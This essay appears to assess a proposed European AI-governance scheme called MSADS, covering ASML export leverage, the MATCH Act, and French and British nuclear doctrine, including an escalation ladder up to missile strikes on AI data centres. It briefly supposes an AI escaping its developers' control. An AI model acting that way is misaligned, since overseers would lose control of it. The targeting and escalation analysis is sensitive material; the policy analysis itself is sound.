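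ASML (2026) reported sales of €11.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including €3.3 billion for servicing and upgrading machines already in factories. It expects €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. Seventeen EUV machines brought in €4.1 billion of the quarter's sales, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). By value, Taiwan bought 32 percent of the equipment, South Korea 31 percent, China 23 percent and the United States 13 percent, leaving about 1 percent for everywhere else, including Europe. TSMC and Samsung, which are among the main customers, both committed during the quarter to ASML's next generation of EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

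ASML's order backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, including €25.5 billion for EUV, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The total was more than a year's sales. ASML now expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to order for 2030. ASML cannot expand quickly by itself because Zeiss has to expand too. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly to finance new capacity, according to the blog longform.social's reading of the annual report.

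The shortage reduces what the Netherlands would lose by refusing a single customer, since others would buy the machine. Refusing Taiwan and South Korea would still be expensive, because together they buy nearly two-thirds of the equipment.

### Who can stop a sale?

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine. An EU regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, sets a common list of items that need a licence, but each member state grants or refuses its own licences and can also require them for unlisted goods on grounds of public security. In written answers to parliament in May 2026, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that under the regulation the policy is neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026).

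The rules name no country, so they can apply to Taiwan as well as China. Techzine reported that the 2025 Dutch controls covered every destination outside the EU. A Dutch minister could therefore block the export of a machine to TSMC in Taiwan under existing law, if national security justified it. Blocking an export to a factory in Arizona would probably take new rules, because an EU-wide general licence lets companies send most listed goods to the United States without applying separately.

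The EU has no agency like the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces American export rules. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that this exposes individual member states to retaliation. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows joint export restrictions against a country that uses trade to force a policy on a member state, but only after a qualified majority of governments agrees that coercion has occurred. Under MSADS, a European promise about chipmaking machines would therefore be mainly a Dutch promise, and a new Dutch cabinet could withdraw it.

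The United States can also restrict ASML's exports under its own laws. American law can cover a foreign-made machine that contains American parts. For most goods and destinations, controlled parts must make up more than a quarter of the value, but Washington can lower that threshold to zero. A second provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Both rules can apply to ASML, and the penalties for violating them could include fines and the loss of access to American technology.

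The Netherlands can therefore stop a sale by itself but cannot guarantee one. That is enough for a European government that wants to restrict the chip supply, but much less useful to one that wants to offer China machines in return for inspections, because Washington could block the delivery.

### Dutch restrictions on sales to China

The Dutch restrictions began in 2019, when heavy American pressure led the government to block ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the government did so at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, and the Dutch and American governments have been extending the controls to those machines ever since.

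| From | Who acted | What the controls reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The most advanced immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000 series up |
| October 2023 | United States | Two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contain American parts |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two models, now under Dutch licences |
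| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

The 2023 rules were the first to impose a national licence requirement, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The American action that October angered Dutch members of parliament, who asked what was left of the country's sovereignty. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, describes the 2024 change mainly as a transfer of control. The Dutch government regained the licensing decisions by copying the relevant American wording into its own rules and agreeing to decide roughly as Washington wanted.

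Members of Congress think the Dutch rules are still too loose. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would extend the controls to all immersion DUV machines and restrict the repair, software updates and spare parts that ASML supplies to advanced Chinese factories. American toolmakers already cannot provide such services there.

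The Senate bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would allow 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. The House text would cover foreign products containing any amount of controlled American content, and would expire after five years.

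The Dutch government says it shares the security concern but objects to American law governing Dutch exports. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," Sjoerdsma said, referring to ASML's home town. He lobbied in Washington in June. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill. The European Commission also opposes it. In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

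### If ASML stopped delivering machines

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chip output would keep growing for about a year and then level off. The machines already in factories would keep working. A new machine takes months to install and adjust, and a wafer then spends about three months passing through the factory, so a machine withheld today would not have produced its first chips for roughly a year.

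It might even keep growing slowly after that, because newer designs get more computing power from each wafer and TSMC could shift some capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. The shortage could also appear in memory, since memory makers bought 46 percent of ASML's equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and the newest memory chips also need EUV.

### If ASML stopped servicing them

Ending service would do more damage. ASML keeps full-time staff in customers' factories to adjust machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think all of China's advanced tools would be unusable within a year without this help, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a milder estimate, that the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

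ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines in China are Chinese, so they could stay and work for the chipmakers directly. Parts are harder to replace. For example, a DUV machine uses up its laser, which usually comes from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might provide a substitute, and unauthorised parts dealers are common in the industry. Hindustan Times adds that a Chinese lithography company could take the machines apart to learn from them.

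Those substitutes exist for DUV, but there is probably no other source for the most important parts of the EUV machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a service ban would be more severe there. However, TSMC's engineers are very experienced and its factories presumably hold spare parts, so nobody outside these companies can say with much confidence how many months the machines would keep running.

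### Why installed chips would keep running

Finished chips need electricity, cooling and software to run, but nothing more from ASML, so AI chips already in data centres would keep working until they failed or became obsolete. ASML cannot switch off a data centre, and a project that already had enough chips could ignore the embargo.

The next table roughly estimates the effect on the world's stock of AI compute. It starts with the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and assumes normal growth of 2.6 times a year. It also assumes that yearly chip production stays at its first-year level if deliveries stop, and ends after 18 months if servicing stops too. These last two assumptions are harsh, and the table doesn't account for chips that wear out.

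| Years after ASML stops | Normal growth | No new machines | No new machines or servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 million | 42 million | 42 million |
| 2 | 108 million | 67 million | 54 million |
| 3 | 281 million | 93 million | 54 million |

If ASML stopped only its deliveries, the world would after three years have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. If ASML stopped servicing machines as well, the world would have a fifth. Even then, the stock of compute would more than triple before it levelled off. A stop at ASML could therefore support a long-term limit on compute, such as the cap on chip production in MIRI's draft treaty, but it could not stop a dangerous training run that was due to finish in six months.

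### A threat aimed at China

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so Europe has already used that part of its power. The Netherlands could still restrict more DUV machines and their servicing. This would hurt China because its own lithography companies meet only about 1 percent of its needs, by CSIS's estimate. When chipmakers print advanced chips with DUV, only about 40 percent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their designs any further with the tools they have.

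Chinese companies have been stockpiling chipmaking equipment in case sales are banned. They accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese factories, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A new ban on sales might have little effect on them before 2029. This is why the servicing clause in the MATCH Act matters most.

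A wider ban would also affect products unrelated to frontier AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and needs DUV machines to make more. Chips of this kind go into cars and household electronics, and European carmakers buy them.

### A threat aimed at Taiwan or the United States

A threat to withhold EUV machines would be much stronger against Taiwan and South Korea, which have no alternative supplier and are expanding chip production as fast as they can. It would also be the only way to put significant pressure on American AI developers. The United States buys just 13 percent of ASML's equipment because most American AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. To restrain an American company, the Netherlands would have to punish Taiwan for a policy that Taiwan does not control.

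ASML would lose a great deal from a Dutch embargo on American chip supplies. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States together bought 76 percent of its equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Washington could also stop Cymer from sending parts for the light source, and ASML could not then finish EUV machines for any customer. CSIS says the United States might also respond with tariffs or withhold weapons or intelligence if Europeans defied its export rules. An embargo would presumably provoke at least as strong a response.

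The United States also depends on Europe. If the US government crippled ASML, it would stop the expansion of the factories that supply Nvidia, so it would hesitate too. ChinaTalk cites a case in which Europe successfully resisted American pressure. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the sanctions a few months later. However, those governments were refusing an American demand in order to defend a project they considered vital, not trying to make the United States give up a technology it considered vital.

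### Europe's dependence on American AI

Europe has little AI compute to rely on in a dispute. Only about 18 percent of the world's total is outside the United States and China, and Europe shares that with Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. American companies also own some of the chips in Europe, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the European cloud market.

Europe has more than 3,000 data centres, according to CSIS, but most were not built for frontier AI. The European Commission planned in 2026 to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years, or about 17 percent growth a year. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew by 160 percent in one year. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Europe's share would shrink.

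The French company Mistral is the best-known European developer of frontier models. ASML owns a stake in it, and revaluing that stake added about €510 million to ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026. Europeans discovered in June that Mistral cannot yet replace the leading American models.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, wherever they were, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut the models off for all its customers that evening to be sure of complying (Fortune, 2026). Nachez, in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic’s Fable 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a large language model.

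Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 June that European governments, companies and research institutions had lost access without notice or any timetable for getting it back. NATO lost access too. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

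Europeans could not know whether the order would last a week or a year, so they had to plan for the worst. French politicians urged the government to support Mistral more quickly. On 14 June the European Commission said it was assessing the effects on European users, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Nobody in these accounts proposed withholding lithography machines in response.

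There was a practical reason not to. The American order took effect within hours, while an order to ASML would have taken about a year to slow the growth of chip output. European users would have had no access in the meantime, and the United States could have withdrawn other models or cloud services as well. Countries can use a threat that takes effect this slowly in negotiations that last for years, but it offers little protection against a sudden cut-off.

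### Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government tried a more forceful measure against Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen that makes cheap, simple chips for cars and electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September, the government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions. It said it feared that management was moving technology and production out of Europe. CSIS also attributes the decision partly to American pressure, because a new US rule threatened to extend sanctions on Wingtech to companies it owned.

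On 4 October, China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of its chips to a plant in Dongguan for finishing, so European carmakers began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each. Honda had to stop production in Mexico. China started to allow exemptions in November, after talks between President Trump and President Xi, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

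Within seven weeks, the Netherlands found that legal control of a company's headquarters did not give it control of the supply chain. Much of the damage fell on carmakers in other countries, which had no say in the Dutch decision. The exemptions also depended heavily on a deal between Washington and Beijing in which the Dutch had no part. Under MSADS, European states would face similar problems if one of them acted before they had agreed how to share the losses.

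China might not respond to export controls on ASML as it did over Nexperia. Taking control of a Chinese-owned company was a greater provocation than refusing a licence, and the Netherlands had blocked exports of EUV machines to China for six years without suffering anything so disruptive. But China now has more ways to respond. ASML depends on Chinese rare earths for some critical components, according to TrendForce (2025). In 2026 China also adopted rules that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act became law, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

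### Would Europe suffer first?

The MATCH Act's supporters think ASML's position gives enough leverage over China to justify the lost sales. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. If he is right, ASML would only be giving up sales it was going to lose later.

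ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says the restrictions would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking-tool market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. The CSIS analysis concludes more broadly that a country has influence over its customers only while they still buy from it, so each ban leaves it with less trade that it can threaten to cut off later.

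Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That figure must include lost machine sales, because estimates of ASML's service revenue in China are usually only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or about 3 percent of its 2026 sales. China provided 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 and should provide about 20 percent in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. At ASML's usual profit margin, those sales yield about €5 billion in profit before research and overheads, slightly more than the company spends on research in a year.

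Losing its Chinese sales would hurt ASML, but the company could survive it. Without any sales to China in 2026, ASML would still sell about €35.5 billion of machines and services, more than it sold worldwide in 2025. Customers elsewhere are also waiting for machines. The claim that Europe would suffer first is therefore weak if it refers only to ASML's sales in China. It is much stronger if it includes Chinese retaliation against European carmakers. It is stronger still for a threat against Taiwan or the United States, because ASML would risk losing most of its business and Europe would risk losing its access to AI.

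ASML could help a compute regime without threatening anyone. It sells so few EUV machines that inspectors could keep a complete list of them, and its engineers visit or work at the factories that use them. With ASML's delivery and service records, inspectors could estimate how many advanced chips each factory could make and compare that with the number it declared. Chipmakers would object to sharing those records. If a service ban forced ASML's staff to leave China, the DUV machines there would also be harder to track, because the staff are among the few foreigners who can see what those factories are doing.

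## Could France and Britain back the regime with force?

France and Britain can threaten almost any attacker with unbearable losses. Under MSADS, they would instead use force to make another country, possibly the United States, give up a dangerous AI project. Both governments reserve their nuclear weapons for self-defence, and their current public doctrines do not treat foreign AI development as a threat to their vital interests. Neither country has conventional missiles that could reach an American data centre from Europe.

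### The escalation ladder

MSADS recommends that France and Britain prepare in three ways. They would make their nuclear forces harder to destroy and persuade other governments that developing AI past certain points outside a shared framework endangers everyone. They would also announce in advance how they might respond, while leaving the exact thresholds ambiguous. One threshold would be AI doing a substantial share of AI research outside the framework. Others would be vaguer, such as a government refusing to show how it uses its compute or making its lead hard to reverse.

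A country that crossed a threshold would first face market restrictions, such as limits on chipmaking machines, and then cyberattacks and sabotage. Conventional missile strikes on data centres would come last, if leaders judged that waiting had become more dangerous than attacking. Nuclear weapons would be held in reserve to deter retaliation. The author estimates that France could destroy about half of the US economy and kill about 20 percent of the US population, and he thinks this threat would stop Washington from answering a missile strike with nuclear weapons.

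He expects frightened states to escalate with or without such a plan. In his example, Russia fires growing salvos of conventional missiles at American AI sites, and then perhaps a few nuclear ones, before the United States can secure a permanent lead. He hopes an early European announcement would lead to cooperation before anyone reached that point.

He calls the announcement a warning rather than a threat because Europe would not be seeking a gain, would offer cooperation at the same time, and would address every country equally. Under Schelling's distinction, it would be a warning only if French leaders feared a foreign superintelligence enough to want to strike when the time came. If they had doubts, other governments would see it as a threat.

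One of the main purposes of the announcement is to change public opinion in other countries, and this is the part the author is least sure about. He accepts that people might see it as foreign interference and become more hostile to cooperation. He also guesses that France would not start applying this pressure until AI was already doing much of the work of AI research. If so, France would probably begin too late to get the full benefit of the early warnings his plan depends on.

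### Two small nuclear forces

| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Fewer than 300 after 2008; now increasing, and the number is secret | About 225 |
| Missile submarines | Four, with at least one always at sea | Four, with one always at sea |
| Submarine missile | M51, French, range about 10,000 km | Trident II D5, leased from the US, range roughly 7,400 to 12,000 km |
| Other nuclear weapons | Cruise missiles carried by Rafale aircraft | None |
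| Who can order their use | The president | The prime minister |

The French details come from *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a French Ministry of the Armed Forces brochure revised in June 2026. The British details come mainly from *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a UK government guide published in August 2026. The Trident missile's range comes from the Arms Control Association, and the British warhead total for the start of 2025 comes from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United Kingdom*. Britain could not use all 225 warheads at once. Kristensen and Korda (2024) estimated in *British nuclear forces* that about 120 were available for use and that the submarine on patrol carried about 40.

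Britain's prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but the country could not maintain its force for long without American help. It gets its missiles from the United States under a 1963 agreement, and a 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange nuclear materials and technology. The British government calls its warhead design sovereign, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2020) describes the current warhead as based on the American W76. Britain is also buying at least twelve F-35A aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs in a crisis, but the bombs would be American and under American control. A British government that threatened American data centres would therefore be threatening its own supplier. France makes its own warheads, missiles and submarines, so it would have more freedom to act.

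France and Britain have recently moved closer on nuclear policy. In their joint statement of 10 July 2025, published in the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), they describe their nuclear forces as "independent, but can be coordinated" and agree that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. According to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), Britain had never before publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States, and France had never publicly said that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone.

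The UK-France Nuclear Steering Group covers nuclear policy, capabilities and operations. It first met in Paris on 10 December 2025, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration*. MSADS would need a forum like this to agree on thresholds, but the Northwood Declaration doesn't commit either country to any particular response.

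### What French and British doctrine allows

President Macron set out the latest French doctrine on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the submarine base in Brittany (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). He ordered an increase in warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). His reasons were rivals' improving defences, new regional powers, the possibility of adversaries acting together, and nuclear proliferation.

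He also announced "forward deterrence", under which allies can take part in French nuclear exercises and France may temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to their territory. According to Newsday, this is the first time France has allowed such deployments. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

French doctrine would give MSADS some useful precedents. France deliberately does not define its vital interests. Fayet (2026) notes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that France has held since a 1972 White Paper that events outside its territory can affect these interests. Macron has also said that strong conventional forces can make an adversary reveal its intentions early, which is the purpose of the lower steps of the MSADS ladder.

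But the armed forces ministry says France would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and never for aggression or coercion. Under MSADS, France would rely on its nuclear arsenal for protection while attacking another country's data centre to change that country's policy. French officials would struggle to describe this as strictly defensive.

The doctrine also concerns aggression by states, in any form, so a government that used AI to attack France could trigger it. It fits poorly when a company trains a powerful model, because the company has not attacked anyone. An AI that escaped its developers' control would fit even less well, because no government would have intended the harm.

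Britain similarly would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and it keeps the details ambiguous. It has assigned its nuclear forces to NATO since 1962, so one of their purposes is to defend the United States. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* finds that Britain's public doctrine has hardly changed in three decades. The think tank wants new wording and a less powerful nuclear weapon, but its aim is to complicate Russia's decisions.

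None of the main public texts, including Macron's speech, the French brochure, the British guide and the Northwood Declaration, mentions AI. The closest thing to a link is in the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021*. In it, Britain promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation commitments, but reserved the right to reconsider if "emerging technologies" came to have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons.

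BASIC, a British security think tank, thought the government had probably left the phrase vague on purpose and suggested that it might cover drone swarms. Tom Plant, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Britain changes policy so it can use nuclear weapons*, did not think it covered cyberattacks alone. The 2026 guide does not repeat the clause, although the government says the guide is only a summary. The promise protects only states without nuclear weapons, so the clause does not affect the United States or China.

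A French president could extend France's nuclear doctrine to cover AI with one speech, since presidents have always adjusted it that way. Convincing other governments that France meant it would be much harder. Macron leaves office in May 2027, and his successor could add AI to the doctrine or reverse Macron's changes.

### Would Washington or Beijing believe the warning?

A threat of force is more credible when the state making it has more at stake than its target. France could argue that its independence was at risk, while the United States would only be giving up a chance of dominance. But American leaders who thought they were racing China might believe their country's survival was at stake too, and Mazarr and colleagues found that strongly motivated states are the hardest to deter.

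Attacking an ally would do France or Britain serious harm. Suppose, with invented values, that losing its independence would do France 100 units of harm. A strike on American data centres would do 20 units of harm through lost protection, trade and technology. It would also carry a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that did another 100 units, which adds 5 units on average. The strike would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to French independence by more than 25 percentage points. If it had a 30 percent chance of stopping the project, French leaders would need to be more than 83 percent sure that the finished AI would end their country's independence (0.25 ÷ 0.3).

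If the loss from breaking relations with China were only 5 units, they would need to be only 33 percent sure by the same calculation. On these figures, the same warning to every country would be much more believable in Beijing than in Washington. American officials might ignore it, and Chinese officials might conclude that it was really meant for them.

The author thinks the steps before a missile strike would already have destroyed France's relationship with Washington. If so, the damage would begin at a much lower level of escalation, and other Europeans would share it. Poland, for example, could lose American protection because of a French decision on which it had no vote. The French ministry says France's nuclear forces cannot replace the protection the United States provides through NATO, and Macron has ruled out giving allies a strict guarantee.

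France and Britain would also struggle to reach the targets. Only their nuclear missiles could cross the Atlantic. France's naval cruise missile has a range of about 1,000 kilometres, and Britain's American-made Tomahawks can fly about 1,600. A French submarine in the Gulf of Mexico could hit xAI's site in Memphis, a little over 500 kilometres inland. But it carries only about twenty torpedoes and missiles. A full load might be enough to cut the power to one or two sites, but it would not stop a developer with a dozen. France could not safely put a conventional warhead on one of its long-range ballistic missiles either, because American radar operators would have to assume it was nuclear.

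Macron complained that Europe's nuclear forces have a glaring lack of conventional support, such as the ability to strike deep inside an adversary's territory. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, describes an extra €1.2 billion for faster cruise missiles, conventional ballistic missiles and long-range drones. Germany, Britain and France are also working together on very long-range missiles. Vautrin expects any war in which France needed such weapons to take place in Europe, so these programmes will do little to bring targets in Texas or Inner Mongolia within range.

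France would also have to know when a rival had crossed a threshold. The author is confident that it would, because French engineers work in the leading AI laboratories. But those engineers could quickly lose their access, as Anthropic's foreign employees did in June 2026, and any who passed secrets to Paris would risk prison.

Ambiguous thresholds would make all this harder, because the automation of AI research, unlike an invasion of France, has no obvious starting point. American officials could cross a threshold without noticing, or notice and assume France would do nothing. France would then have to escalate or let its later warnings become less credible.

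Foreign governments could mistake a French threat of sanctions for a nuclear threat. If France called a foreign AI project an existential threat, it would be using the language that nuclear states use when they hint at nuclear weapons. French doctrine includes the option of a one-time nuclear warning strike to show that the nature of a conflict has changed. A government that heard France talk of warnings and ambiguous limits might think of that strike, even if France had only sanctions in mind. France could reduce this danger by saying publicly that it would never use nuclear weapons over AI development alone, but that would also weaken the pressure it could exert.

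### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

The author argues that missile strikes need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine regularly hits targets inside Russia and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. He thinks this is partly because the strikes do not threaten the Russian state's existence, and partly because using nuclear weapons would isolate Russia from partners it needs. He expects similar considerations to restrain the United States.

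The evidence is stronger than his brief account suggests. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed or damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia still did not use nuclear weapons. The previous month, India and Pakistan had attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days and then stopped. In his March speech, Macron said that salvos of missiles had recently fallen on nuclear-armed states, and concluded that Europe must prepare for major conflicts below the nuclear threshold.

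France would be in a very different position from Ukraine. Russia had invaded Ukraine, which therefore had a clear right to defend itself and little left to lose. Ukraine's strikes also grew in range and number over several years, which gave Russia time to get used to them. A French strike on an American data centre would be a peacetime attack on an ally. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia never had to wonder whether an incoming missile carried one.

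The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the risk was small. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2022. Governments have survived several risky confrontations since, but that is weak evidence about the chance of disaster in a new kind of crisis.

The United States could also respond in many ways without using nuclear weapons. It could sink the submarine that fired the missiles, bomb French bases, or cut European companies off from American cloud services and payment systems. France's nuclear arsenal might deter an attempt to destroy the country, but it would not protect France from most of these responses.

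### Is preventive force legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The UN Security Council can also authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto any resolution against it.

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have started. Others, including the British government, accept force against an attack that is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that such force was justified only if the need for self-defence was instant and overwhelming and left no time for deliberation. A third group would allow force against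 more distant dangers if waiting would make them unstoppable. The United States moved towards that position after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but most governments reject it.

MSADS would need something close to the third position, and neither France nor Britain accepts it. Britain's attorney general told Parliament in 2004 that international law does not allow force against a remote threat. In a 2019 paper on cyber operations, the French armed forces ministry accepted force against an imminent and certain attack, but rejected preventive self-defence.

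The best legal argument for MSADS is that a state might have only one chance to act. In 2017 another British attorney general listed the likelihood of further chances to act among the factors that help decide whether an attack is imminent. But he was talking mainly about terrorists. Somebody also still had to be planning an attack, and a government that trained a model to gain economic and military power might never intend one.

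The law also draws little distinction between warnings and threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if using that force would be illegal. Governments could therefore violate Article 2(4) just by announcing the top step of Europe's ladder. Market restrictions would not raise this problem, although they might break trade rules.

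Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor is the closest precedent for a preventive strike on a technology. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, which France had helped to build near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi nuclear bomb. The Security Council, including France, Britain and the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, called it a grave breach of international law.

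Under MSADS, Paris and London would have to defend a similar argument about data centres, with weaker evidence of military intent. The Osirak strike also gives little support for prevention, because Iraq then built a larger secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Stuxnet shows how a state can avoid much of this debate. Most experts attribute the cyberweapon, discovered in 2010, to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility. Iran did not claim a right to retaliate with force, and the Security Council did not condemn anyone. Legal experts at a NATO-linked research centre later agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack.

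Denial would be much harder under MSADS. If Europe had announced that it might sabotage a dangerous AI project, it would be the first suspect when one failed. France has been caught carrying out sabotage before. In 1985 its agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand police arrested two of them within days, and France eventually had to apologise and pay $7 million.

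The law would be more favourable to using force against members of a finished regime. Members could agree in advance that others might disable or even strike their facilities if they broke the rules, and a state that has consented to an act has much less ground to call it illegal. But Europe would need the escalation ladder for countries that had refused to join and so had not given that consent.

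### Could AI disarm France and Britain first?

France and Britain could not protect the regime if the leading AI power learned to destroy their nuclear forces. AI might find submarines by picking out faint signals in data from many ocean sensors. It might also help attackers break into military communications, or make missile defences more effective. MSADS says neither country is preparing for these dangers. Their public documents do not discuss AI, but their classified planning may. The French ministry says it models future defences, and asserts that offence will always beat defence.

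The author guesses that a country such as the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. Delaney also thinks nuclear deterrence would be very hard to overcome, but does not estimate how long it would take. Like Fearon, he notes that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. He also doubts that swarms of tiny drones could jam every missile launcher by setting off small explosions, so dozens of warheads might survive.

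The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, even without AGI. They said submarines remained the hardest targets.

Delaney's argument about dozens of surviving warheads fits China, which has around 600, better than it fits Britain or France. Britain and France send most of their deterrent to sea in very few submarines, and an attacker who found one would destroy all the warheads aboard. The table shows the chance that at least one submarine would survive, assuming the attacks on each succeed or fail independently.

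| Chance of destroying each submarine | One at sea | Two at sea | Four at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

On an ordinary day, France and Britain each have one submarine at sea, or two between them. Sending out more in a crisis would help against an attacker with a moderate chance of success, but not against a new sensor that could find nearly all of them. Even so, a 10 percent chance of being hit by 40 nuclear warheads would probably deter most governments. France and Britain could therefore still deter an attacker even if their submarines' estimated chance of surviving fell sharply.

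They might not feel safe, though. The author worries that a government unsure whether its submarines could be tracked might let commanders launch without political approval, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Either policy would make accidental nuclear war more likely, even if nobody had found a way to track the submarines.

He suggests that France restore the land-based missiles it gave up after the Cold War, perhaps on mobile launchers in several European countries. An attacker would then need a second method of disarming France. But Macron presents the dismantling of those missiles as proof of France's good record on arms control, and host countries might not want to become targets.

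New forces also take a long time to build. If AGI arrived in 2030, the following three to five years would end between 2033 and 2035, but France's next missile submarine, *L'Invincible*, will not sail until 2036. Britain expects its new submarines from the early 2030s. Both countries' new submarines will replace ageing ones, so the fleets will not grow. France could spread its nuclear-armed Rafales among allied air bases much sooner, and Macron has already begun discussing this with France's partners.

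## How could Europe start such a regime, and would the United States and China join?

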